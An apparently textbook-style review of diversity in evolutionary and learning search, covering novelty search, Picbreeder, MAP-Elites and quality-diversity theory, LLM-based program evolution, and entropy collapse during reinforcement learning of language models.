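In the hard maze, the fitness score led robots the wrong way. Fitness search may have failed for that reason or because its population lost diversity. The main comparison can't separate the two explanations, because novelty search both removes the misleading score and rewards variety.

Random selection doesn't use the misleading fitness score, yet it solved the hard maze about as rarely as fitness search did. Removing the score was therefore not enough, and novelty search must have succeeded because of its pressure to spread out. This doesn't tell us why fitness search failed. We would need to know how varied the randomly selected robots were, but Lehman and Stanley plotted end points only for the other two methods. Random selection loses variants through drift, so those populations may have had little variety too. In the medium maze, the fitness score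 was useful despite the dead ends, since fitness search solved it every time and random selection only about half the time.

A shortage of genetic variety is an unlikely explanation. NEAT groups similar networks into species and limits competition between the groups, including in the fitness runs. If those populations lacked diversity, they probably lacked diversity of behaviour.

The test that rewarded an unusual distance from the goal comes closer to separating the explanations. It used the same distance measure as fitness search but no longer preferred small distances to large ones. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, against 3 for fitness search (the paper gives 4 in this comparison). Dropping the preference for small distances and rewarding varied ones together helped somewhat. The remaining gap, between 11 and novelty search's 39, depends on which differences are rewarded. Robots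 at opposite ends of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so distance alone may not distinguish a robot on the right route from one in a dead end.

The most direct evidence comes from Mouret's 2009 replication, which Lehman and Stanley summarize. Mouret used an algorithm without NEAT's genetic protection and tried several combinations of scores on the same task. Searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones. The misleading fitness score evidently did not prevent success as long as something else preserved a variety of behaviour.

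Both explanations are probably needed. The score favoured robots that entered the dead end, and once selection had removed robots that behaved differently, few were left that could lead the population out. If the score had not been misleading, the loss of variety might have done no harm. In an empty room, moving closer to the goal always helps, so near-identical robots could drive there. The opened maze shows that variety is not sufficient for success either. The experiments therefore support the claim that losing variety of behaviour is harmful when the score is misleading and the lost behaviours include the stepping stones to the goal, but not the broader claim that lost diversity causes failure.

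### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned its shade or colour. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT produced 15 new ones from them. Users could publish the results, and others could continue from them. Nobody set a goal for the site as a whole, but its users found recognizable skulls, butterflies, cars and apples among pictures that are mostly shapeless blobs.

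Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six of these pictures again, this time with each picture as a set target. They used the site's software but replaced the users with a fitness score that compared each candidate with the target pixel by pixel. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and ran the search 20 times for each target, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

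| Target | Runs that succeeded | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the original network | Average connections when evolved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target. The skull's ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept these because they liked them, but a search that scored pictures on their resemblance to a skull would have discarded them. They argue that a better measure of resemblance would make the search even more likely to discard the necessary ancestors.

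This explains the skull better than it explains the simple pattern. The simple pattern came from the first generation, so it had no ancestors to discard, but 6 of 20 runs still failed to reach it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure and let only the connection strengths evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. So part of the difficulty seems to be matching any exact picture while also changing the network's structure.

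The comparison is also uneven, because the users had to find something interesting while the program had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. The figure of 74 generations also understates the search behind the original discovery, because it counts only the skull's direct ancestors. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, work with 9,758 pictures published on the site and put the average session at slightly over 20 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, that is roughly three million pictures over the site's lifetime, compared with 4.5 million in a single unsuccessful run by Woolley and Stanley. Picbreeder's users did find thousands of interesting pictures, but only through a long search.

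They answer that we should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can repeat one of them. That is reasonable if we want discoveries in general, but less so if we need one particular thing, such as a robot that walks.

### The same skull, drawn by a different network

A better search method can reach the skull even when it is the target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a network on the coordinates and correct colour of every pixel, and it drew a virtually identical skull. They first had to rearrange the original network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the irregular structure that NEAT had evolved.

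Kumar and colleagues focused on how the two networks drew the skull. Each internal unit responds to every pixel, so its activity can be displayed as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation" because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces and mixes together things that should be separate. They call the orderly alternative a "unified factored representation".

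They then varied one connection strength at a time. In the Picbreeder network, this could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, it distorted the picture without any clear pattern. Both networks draw the skull equally well, but small changes to the Picbreeder network produce many more sensible variations. This kind of loss would not show up in any measure of the finished pictures.

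Kumar and colleagues display examples that show each network at its best, though they say these are representative and have published the full set. A harder problem is that the networks differ in more than whether there was a target. People chose the ancestors of one network, its structure grew gradually, and symmetry appeared long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues discuss all of these as possible causes and don't claim to have separated their effects.

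Later work suggests that the target is less decisive than it seemed. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its connection strengths, and trained it on the same picture. Some of the internal symmetry came back, but it was fragile and weaker than in the original. They also removed redundant units from ordinary trained networks and found more orderly structure, but only at certain depths. The target was the same throughout, so the shape of the network must matter too.

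Stanley and Lehman have since revised their view. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the internal activity of the first. They rewarded the first network both for drawing the right picture and for having activity that was easy to compress. Its internal patterns became much more regular. The 2025 paper had suggested that such regularity might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but gradient descent with an additional term in its score may be enough.

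Some evidence suggests that the difference matters when networks are retrained. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a picture and checked what happened to the rest. The networks with orderly representations forgot substantially less. This held only when the new material suited the existing representation and the changes were small. All the networks were tiny.

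Woolley and Stanley had reported a different problem, that the networks they evolved towards a target were bloated. This is true of the simple pattern and the crescent. But in the runs they illustrate, the final networks had between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target, which is far more than the simple pattern needs and far fewer than the original butterfly had. The size may be due more to how they set up the search than to having a target.

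### Do ambitious objectives mislead?

Lehman and Stanley generalize from this work in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, arguing that the more ambitious an objective is, the less we learn from measuring progress towards it. We can usually recognize the last few steps to a distant goal, but the early ones may look nothing like it, so a search that scores steps by their resemblance to the goal discards them. Woolley and Stanley add that natural evolution produced flight and human intelligence without aiming for either.

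The mazes show what happens when a score is deceptive, but not how often ambitious goals have deceptive scores, because Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to contain dead ends. A goal can also be difficult because it is far away, even if every step towards it improves the score. The walking robots are better evidence because nobody deliberately made that task deceptive, but they are only one task.

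Gradient descent's success with the skull is a more direct counterexample, but a limited one. The algorithm was given the correct value of every pixel, so the task didn't require discovering what a skull looks like. Someone looking for a new drug or a new kind of engine has no such answer to copy. The thesis is most plausible for goals like these, where we can describe what we want but not what it will look like or what has to come first.

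Novelty search still relies on some knowledge of the goal, because somebody has to define the behaviour to vary. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position because the task was to reach a location. A definition based on average speed would have ignored the goal just as completely and might have been useless. Lehman and Stanley warn against reading their results as proof that novelty search is "better". They recommend it as one source of guidance among several, and suggest using an objective to refine what it finds.

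Removing the objective doesn't guarantee variety either. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of its users and gave them no target. The models often published dozens of minor variations on the same picture. The models' archives scored 0.614 on a measure of how widely the pictures spread, about the same as random choices (0.612) and below the human archive (0.681). Replacing a quarter of the models' choices with random ones raised the score to 0.638. Giving the model a thousand different personalities raised it to 0.665, although 10–20% of the pictures in archives with many personalities were uninterpretable noise.

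Earle and colleagues noticed that the model always had a clear favourite, even among very varied pictures. A single judge with stable tastes may act much like an explicit, fixed score. Picbreeder's users had conflicting tastes, so a picture that bored one user could become another's starting point. Their disagreement may have preserved more stepping stones than the absence of a goal did.

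## Quality-diversity algorithms

Novelty search rewards a robot for doing something new, even if it does it badly. Quality-diversity algorithms also measure performance, but each candidate competes only with others of the same kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, trace the idea to Lehman and Stanley, who compared ordinary selection to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed, a contest from which we would learn nothing about how to breed a fast butterfly.

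Programmers were using niching methods to try to protect variety long before this. In fitness sharing, which dates from 1987, the program divides each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates in the population. Suppose a population of 90 contains two kinds of candidate, with raw scores of 10 and 5. The population settles at about 60 of the first kind and 30 of the second, because every candidate then has the same shared score of 1/6. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, as in novelty search, but the raw score still matters.

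Niching looks for separate peaks in the score, but useful variety doesn't always lie on peaks, as Cully and Demiris (2017) point out in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*. A walking robot needs slow gaits as well as fast ones. If the score is speed and has only one peak, the population gathers there and the slow gaits disappear. Quality-diversity algorithms avoid this by defining the kinds of candidate separately from the score.

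### MAP-Elites on a small grid

MAP-Elites, the most popular of these algorithms, keeps its candidates in a grid. The user chooses a score and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges. Suppose we want fast robots, and our features are height and weight. After the program tests some random designs, its grid contains the following speeds, each from the fastest robot so far in that height and weight range.

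| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 3 | empty |
| Tall | empty | 8 | 2 |

The program then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies the robot there with a small mutation, and measures the child's speed, height and weight. The child's height and weight determine its cell, which may differ from its parent's. The child takes that cell if it is empty or holds a slower robot.

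Coverage, the share of cells filled, starts at four out of six. The QD-score, the sum of the scores of all candidates in the grid, starts at 18. Here is what three more children might do.

| Child | Speed of current occupant | Result | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, heavy, speed 1 | none | Child enters | 5 of 6 | 19 |
| Short, medium, speed 4 | 3 | Child replaces occupant | 5 of 6 | 20 |
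| Tall, medium, speed 7 | 8 | Program discards child | 5 of 6 | 20 |

The program discards the last child, even though it is the second-fastest robot so far, and keeps one with a speed of 1. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would keep the faster robot and discard the slower one.

In MAP-Elites, a filled cell never becomes empty again, so coverage can't fall. But selection within a cell still uses a single score. If cells are defined by height and weight, a walking robot and a rolling robot that are both tall and heavy can compete for the same cell, and only the faster one is kept. MAP-Elites therefore preserves variety in the features the user chose but can lose any other kind.

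The QD-score needs care too, because it mixes quality with quantity. Five robots with a speed of 4 have the same QD-score as two with a speed of 10.

### Does variety lead to a better best solution?

Some users want the whole grid, but for those who want just the best candidate, variety is useful only if it leads to a better one.

Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether an object was on both the left and the right. The features were how much wiring a network used and how cleanly it divided into modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, even judging only by the best network from each run. Mouret and Clune suspect that the task is deceptive and describe their data as preliminary.

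They also measured coverage, counting every network that each method had tried. The ordinary algorithm filled fewer cells than random sampling, so selecting for performance narrowed the search compared with no selection.

Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of the networks in the grid. Most networks had parents from nearby cells, but the full lineages of four randomly chosen networks passed through many different regions. We would expect this pattern if networks in some regions served as stepping stones to networks in others, but it doesn't show that the indirect routes were necessary.

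*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compares MAP-Elites with two other algorithms, one that maximized only performance and one that treated diversity as a second objective. MAP-Elites found the best robot for locomotion and was the only algorithm that consistently found a robot for every niche. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the problem of recreating pictures that people had bred by hand, and found that quality-diversity search matched the pictures far better than objective-based search did. So a search with a target picture can still succeed, as long as it also keeps pictures that don't yet resemble the target.

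### What the proofs establish

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, mathematically compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Both algorithms had the same mutations and the same number of starting candidates, and the ordinary algorithm's population size equaled the number of cells in MAP-Elites. The only difference was that a child in MAP-Elites competed with the occupant of its own cell, while a child in the ordinary algorithm competed with the worst member of the whole population.

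Their first problem is to choose at most k of n items when each item adds less value the more we already have, as with sensors that cover overlapping areas. The second is to cover all m elements of a larger set with smaller sets whose total weight is as low as possible. Both problems are NP-hard, so Qian and colleagues ask how quickly each algorithm finds a solution within a guaranteed distance of the best. In the table, O(...) gives the growth rate up to a constant factor, w_max and w_min are the highest and lowest weights of a single set, and δ is a small positive constant.

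| | Choosing up to k of n items | Covering m elements using n sets |
|---|---|---|
| What the cells record | Number of items chosen | Number of elements covered |
| MAP-Elites reaches | At least 1 − 1/e (63%) of the best value | At most ln m + 1 times the lowest cost |
| Expected evaluations | O(n²(log n + k)) | O(mn(m + log n + log(w_max/w_min))) |
| Ordinary algorithm, on one bad example | Exponential expected time to exceed (1 + δ)/(2 − δ), or about half, of the best value | Exponential expected time to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the lowest cost |

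The first guarantee extends to problems where adding items doesn't always bring diminishing returns. It becomes 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is 1 if returns always diminish and lower otherwise.

In a ten-element version of the second problem's bad example, one set contains all ten elements and costs 2,048, while ten other sets contain one element each and cost 1 each. The best solution uses the ten small sets and costs 10. If the ordinary algorithm's population consists only of copies of the large set, a single mutation must drop that set and add all ten small ones to make the next improvement, because the score heavily penalizes any uncovered element. MAP-Elites can add the small sets one at a time, because a collection that covers three elements has its own cell and never competes with one that covers all ten.

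The proof for the first problem works similarly. Once a cell contains a good enough selection of i items, adding one particular item produces a good enough selection of i + 1. The chance of picking the right cell and making only that change is at least 1/(en(n + 1)), so each step takes at most en(n + 1) attempts on average. The algorithm needs at most k steps.

The exponential times in these results are averages, and the proofs derive them from a very rare event, in which one starting candidate happens to be the trap and then spreads to the whole population by unmutated copying. Escaping the trap takes so long that even this tiny probability makes the average exponential. The theorems alone therefore don't establish how a typical run goes.

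In the first problem's bad example, a typical run of the ordinary algorithm would fail for a simpler reason. The limit allows about a third of the items, but a random selection contains about half, and every selection over the limit scores −1. Dropping a few items doesn't improve that score, so the algorithm makes no progress. MAP-Elites can gradually reach smaller selections because it keeps those that fall into empty cells.

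MAP-Elites also succeeds here by following the same steps as a greedy algorithm, which adds the best-value item each time and achieves the same guarantees without any variety. The proofs show that separate cells can preserve stepping stones when the features measure progress, but not that variety helps in general.

Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem*, studied the problem of finding the shortest path between every pair of n points in a network. Each pair has its own cell in the grid, and we want the solutions in all of them. The best path to one point is often the start of the best path to another. With mutation alone, the algorithm takes on the order of n⁴ evaluations in the worst case. Adding a step that joins paths from different cells reduces this to O(n^3.5 √(log n)). Established algorithms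 are still faster, but the analysis shows how solutions in some cells can help the search find solutions in others.

### Splitting the objective instead

Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity*, object that most of these comparisons are unfair because MAP-Elites has access to several features of each candidate, while the ordinary algorithm has only one number. Adding up a candidate's strengths and weaknesses into that number throws away information that could have preserved variety. They argue that MAP-Elites should be compared with an algorithm that has several objectives.

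Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, ran such a comparison using lexicase selection. To choose a parent, the program puts the objectives in random order and keeps the candidates that do best on the first one. It narrows these down using the second objective, and so on until one candidate is left or the objectives run out. It reshuffles the objectives for the next parent.

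One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the first mistake. Suppose we split the score into two objectives, one for each half of the board, and have three candidates.

| Candidate | Left half | Right half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 4 | 24 | 28 |

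Selection by total score favours A. Lexicase selection chooses B if it considers the left half first and C if it considers the right half first, so it never chooses A. It keeps specialists without measuring how different they are.

Boldi and colleagues split the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions. With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites, whose cells recorded the knight's final square. Lexicase selection also achieved a higher QD-score, although only MAP-Elites was designed to fill those cells with good solutions.

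They then used a deceptive maze like the one from the novelty search experiments, and split the robot's progress towards the goal into several objectives according to where in the maze it occurred. MAP-Elites found the goal, but more slowly than lexicase selection with several objectives, which again had the higher QD-score. Only lexicase selection with a single objective failed to find the goal, but it is an extreme baseline because it always chooses the top scorer as the parent.

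The results were less clear when the task wasn't deceptive. In another version of the maze, robots scored well by saving energy, and the aim was to find efficient ways of reaching as many places as possible. Boldi and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity methods generally explore better in such cases, but lexicase selection with 64 regions still beat MAP-Elites on QD-score in this maze. Its advantage depended on splitting the score by place, since splitting it by time worked well in the deceptive maze but was less reliable for exploration.

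The experiments covered only two kinds of task, with ten runs per method, but they are still good evidence that a search can escape deception without a diversity term or a grid. Lexicase selection tends to keep populations varied, so the results don't show that a search can succeed without diversity. The method also requires some knowledge of the problem, because someone has to decide how to split the score. Dividing a maze into regions, for example, provides much the same information as recording where each robot ends up. The results fit the view that variety disappears because selection uses a single total score, and that keeping the parts of the score separate can be enough to prevent this.

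### A stored repertoire for a damaged robot

A varied collection can also be useful after the search has ended. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries that nobody had specified in advance. The score was walking speed, and the six features were the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five values per feature, the grid had 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, it contained roughly 13,000 gaits.

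The team then damaged the real robot, for example by removing one or two legs. The robot first tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured its speed. It used the result to update its predictions for that gait and similar ones, then chose another gait by weighing both predicted speed and uncertainty. It stopped when a gait's measured speed reached 90% of the highest speed in its updated predictions for all gaits.

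Recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Depending on the damage, the new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait.

Cully and colleagues tested the method in simulation with parts removed. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second. The same kind of learning without the grid reached only 0.04, and 0.08 after 150 trials. Trying gaits from the grid at random reached 0.21 after 17 trials, so most of the benefit came from having the grid.

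The experiments didn't include a collection of equally fast but similar gaits, so we can't tell exactly how much of the benefit came from variety. Variety probably mattered a lot, because in the paper's example, the gaits that still worked after the robot lost a leg had barely used that leg.

A test with a robotic arm showed the limits of the approach. The arm had various joints stuck or misaligned and had to drop a ball into a bin. It reached the target every time in 12 of 14 damage conditions, but succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs in the other two. The movements it needed in those two cases weren't in its collection.

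### Program search with language models

Language models have made it practical to apply these methods to computer code. Random changes to a program's characters would mostly produce invalid code, as *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026) notes, but a language model can propose sensible edits. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve search in this way. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the system picks a parent program from a database, a model tries to improve it, and an automatic test scores the result before the system stores it for later use.

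According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's developers revealed little about its database except that it was inspired by MAP-Elites and island models. OpenEvolve, an open-source reproduction, combines the two. Each island is a separate population with its own grid. A new program normally joins its parent's island, but the system periodically copies high-scoring programs to other islands. This separation can preserve variety between islands even if each one settles on a single approach.

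The grids usually use simple features. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses the length of the code and its edit distance from the rest of the population, meaning the number of small text changes that separate the programs. These features are easy to compute but capture little of how a program works. As a result, two very different algorithms of similar length may compete for one cell, and two versions of the same algorithm may occupy separate cells.

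The collections can also be small. The system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands by default, and 70% of the time it chooses the best program on an island as the parent. This selection pressure is much stronger than in the original MAP-Elites, where every occupied cell has an equal chance of supplying the parent.

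Variety affects the search through the model's prompt as well as through the choice of parent. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve shows the model a few "inspiration" programs from the grid alongside the parent. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the model gets a summary of the best programs in each cell and of candidates from neighbouring islands, and can then read any of them or none, so it could ignore most of the variety in the archive.

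Experiments have given mixed results on how much these methods contribute. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares two versions of MAP-Elites with a simple rule that admits any program better than the worst one in the population. Only the MAP-Elites versions surpassed AlphaEvolve's results in that test. Some migration between islands also helped, but too much reduced diversity and made the results worse.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that much simpler methods find mathematical bounds about as well as elaborate ones when both search the same space of programs. The choice of that space mattered far more than the choice of search algorithm. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes the strength of those simple methods because they don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, in any of the areas tested. But it also reports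 competitive results with another simple method, so it doesn't show that elaborate archives are needed.

These results are compatible if variety matters mainly early in a search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) finds that on maths problems, the later part of a search mostly adjusts numbers within a program whose structure is already in place. Taking one program from the middle of the run and automatically tuning its numbers often matched or beat the final result. On system design problems, the searches often repeated work they had already discarded, so storing old programs was not enough to prevent this.

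The model that writes the programs may also limit their variety. *DEI* (2026) mixes models from different families to get more varied programs, noting that AlphaEvolve combines a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

### What the variety costs

Someone has to choose the features, and a poor choice can leave out variety that later matters. Cully and colleagues attribute the robotic arm's failures mainly to describing each movement only by where the arm's tip ended up. Their walking robot was less sensitive to the choice. It recovered about as well when they picked six features at random from a human-written list of 63.

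The grid also grows quickly as features are added. With ten features instead of six, the walking robot's grid would have had nearly 10 million cells. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe an alternative that divides the space into a fixed number of regions, regardless of the number of features. This keeps the collection manageable, but each region then covers more kinds of candidate.

The search also spends most of its effort on candidates that are not the best. With 13,000 occupied cells, each equally likely to be chosen, MAP-Elites picks the top gait as a parent only once in every 13,000 attempts on average. Forty million trials would be wasteful if we wanted one gait, but if we want 13,000, that is about 3,000 trials each. Cully and Demiris report that in an earlier experiment, evolving a collection of walking behaviours together was at least five times faster than optimizing each one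 separately.

That saving is little use to someone who needs only one answer and has expensive tests to run. *Record-Remix-Replay* calls MAP-Elites with a language model prohibitively expensive for large GPU programs, where a single evaluation may take a long time on costly hardware.

Choosing parents less evenly can reduce the waste. Cully and Demiris give each candidate a "curiosity score", which rises when its children are added to the collection and falls when they aren't. Selecting by this score gave better collections than the other methods they tested.

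They also describe an experiment in which Lehman and colleagues deleted all but 10 candidates every 100,000 generations. In some set-ups, this increased the number of filled cells by 20% and average quality by 50%. The survivors' descendants could refill the grid, and the repeated extinctions seem to have favoured lineages that were good at producing new kinds of candidate.

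## Entropy collapse when language models are trained on a reward

Quality-diversity algorithms keep old candidates, so a search can return to them. Reinforcement learning usually continues from the current policy alone. If a language model stops using a method, training soon has no examples of that method to reward. Researchers therefore track the policy's token-level entropy during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In most runs without countermeasures, entropy falls to near zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

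### Entropy falls while accuracy rises

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) and were trained without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. Entropy fell steeply at first and then slowly towards zero, while accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

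Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b are fitted to each model and dataset. exp(H) is the model's effective number of choices for the next token, so under the formula accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls. That number can't fall below one, so accuracy has a ceiling of b − a, reached at H = 0. If a were 30 percentage points and b were 70, accuracy would be 10% with two effective choices, 25% with 1.5, and 40% with one.

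When Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve, so a and b seem to depend on the model and the data rather than the algorithm.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left to lose. The fit alone can't establish this, because both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later. A smooth curve would connect them even if the model had learned most of what it could from the problems and lost entropy as a side effect. To separate these explanations, we have to change the entropy and measure the effect on accuracy.

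### Why likely tokens become likelier

The covariance formula for entropy, derived earlier for a population, also applies to the choice of each token, with the token's advantage in place of fitness. Entropy falls when more likely tokens tend to have higher advantages.

Suppose a model continues a solution with "so" 80% of the time and "wait" 20% of the time. If "so" leads to right answers more often, an update might raise its probability to 87%, which lowers the effective number of choices from 1.65 to 1.48. If "wait" is better by the same margin, an update of the same strength lowers the probability of "so" to 71% and raises the effective number to 1.83. The first case is more common because the most likely tokens in a pretrained model are usually good ones.

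Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model and was higher on problems the model usually solved. It also varied widely between tokens, averaging 0.003 over all tokens at the first training step but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the formula on 44 intervals between saved versions of their models. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

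Jin and colleagues describe the same process in terms of whether an answer is better or worse than average. Likely tokens appear in the most samples, so they gain the most probability from better-than-average answers. A worse-than-average answer spreads probability out, because the update takes it from the tokens the model chose and gives it to the others.

To check this, they trained one model without the below-average answers and another without the above-average ones. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first and 0.884 in the second. The first averaged 42.3% accuracy on five maths benchmarks and the second 42.7%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, which learns from both kinds of answer.

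### Clipping

Both the reward and the training algorithm contribute to the collapse. GRPO usually samples a batch of answers and makes several updates from it. To keep the policy close to the one that produced the batch, GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the batch was sampled. It stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once the ratio falls below 1 − ε_low. Both ε values are usually 0.2.

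These limits mostly affect rare tokens, whose probabilities change by larger proportions. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%. If it falls to 98.5%, the probabilities of the other tokens rise by half on average, which takes them past the upper limit, so the batch can't raise them further. If it rises to 99.5%, the other probabilities fall by half on average, which takes them past the lower limit, so the batch can't reduce them further. The upper limit therefore tends to reduce entropy, and the lower limit tends to preserve it.

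Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect by giving models random rewards, which can't favour likely tokens on average. With both ε values at 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, because the upper limit had the stronger effect. Their proof assumes that one token dominates at each position, which is a reasonable approximation for pretrained models. In one they examined, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. In a model with random initial weights, which spreads probability almost evenly, random rewards left entropy roughly unchanged.

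With real rewards, entropy fell even after Park and colleagues removed the clipping rule's upper limit, so the reward and the clipping rule both contribute. The clipping rule is much easier to change, and Jin and colleagues tried several settings on one maths model.

| Clipping | ε_low | ε_high | Final entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Looser upper limit | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
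| Looser lower limit | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Tighter lower limit | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| None | – | – | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Raising ε_high from 0.20 to 0.28 left the model with about thirty times as much entropy and slightly lower accuracy.

Entropy also depends on the number of updates per batch. With one update, the policy is still the same as the one that produced the answers, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Entropy still fell from about 0.37 to 0.118, and with four updates per batch it fell to 0.018. The additional updates raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

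### Fewer and more similar problems

Jin and colleagues also trained the model on smaller sets of problems. They grouped about 17,000 problems by similarity and took 616 from the largest groups. Entropy ended at 0.024 with this set, 0.029 with 616 problems chosen at random, and 0.118 with the full set. Sets of similar problems gave lower entropy than random sets at four of the five sizes tested.

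A likely reason is that models soon learn to reliably solve the few problems they keep seeing, and Cui and colleagues found the highest covariance on problems that the model usually solved. But the collapse wasn't necessarily harmful. Average accuracy was 45.1% with the 616 similar problems and 44.1% with the full set, but only 41.2% with the 616 random ones.

### Raising accuracy without losing entropy

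Jin and colleagues found that a model can become more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy. They measured the model's entropy before training and added an entropy bonus whenever it fell below that level, strengthening the bonus for as long as entropy stayed too low. Entropy dropped sharply at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around its starting value, while accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising. The model's average accuracy at the end was about the same as with plain GRPO. The formula R = −a exp(H) + b, which relates accuracy to entropy, therefore describes ordinary training but is not a general limit on what a model can learn.

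Cui and colleagues doubt that the formula is universal, and it doesn't hold under their own countermeasures. A small fraction of tokens causes most of the collapse, so they restricted only those. Clip-Cov ignores about 0.02% of tokens, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance, or 0.02% in the larger model. When entropy under GRPO reached its plateau, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. Both methods improved average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

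| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with ε_high = 0.28 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

This is the best evidence that preventing collapse can help, at least for the larger model. But higher entropy doesn't seem to be enough to improve accuracy. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary entropy bonus of the right strength kept entropy stable but didn't outperform their other runs, and a KL penalty stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy. The gains from the covariance methods also didn't appear in Jin and colleagues' maths model, which averaged 45.0% accuracy with Clip-Cov and 43.5% with KL-Cov, compared with 45.0% with GRPO.

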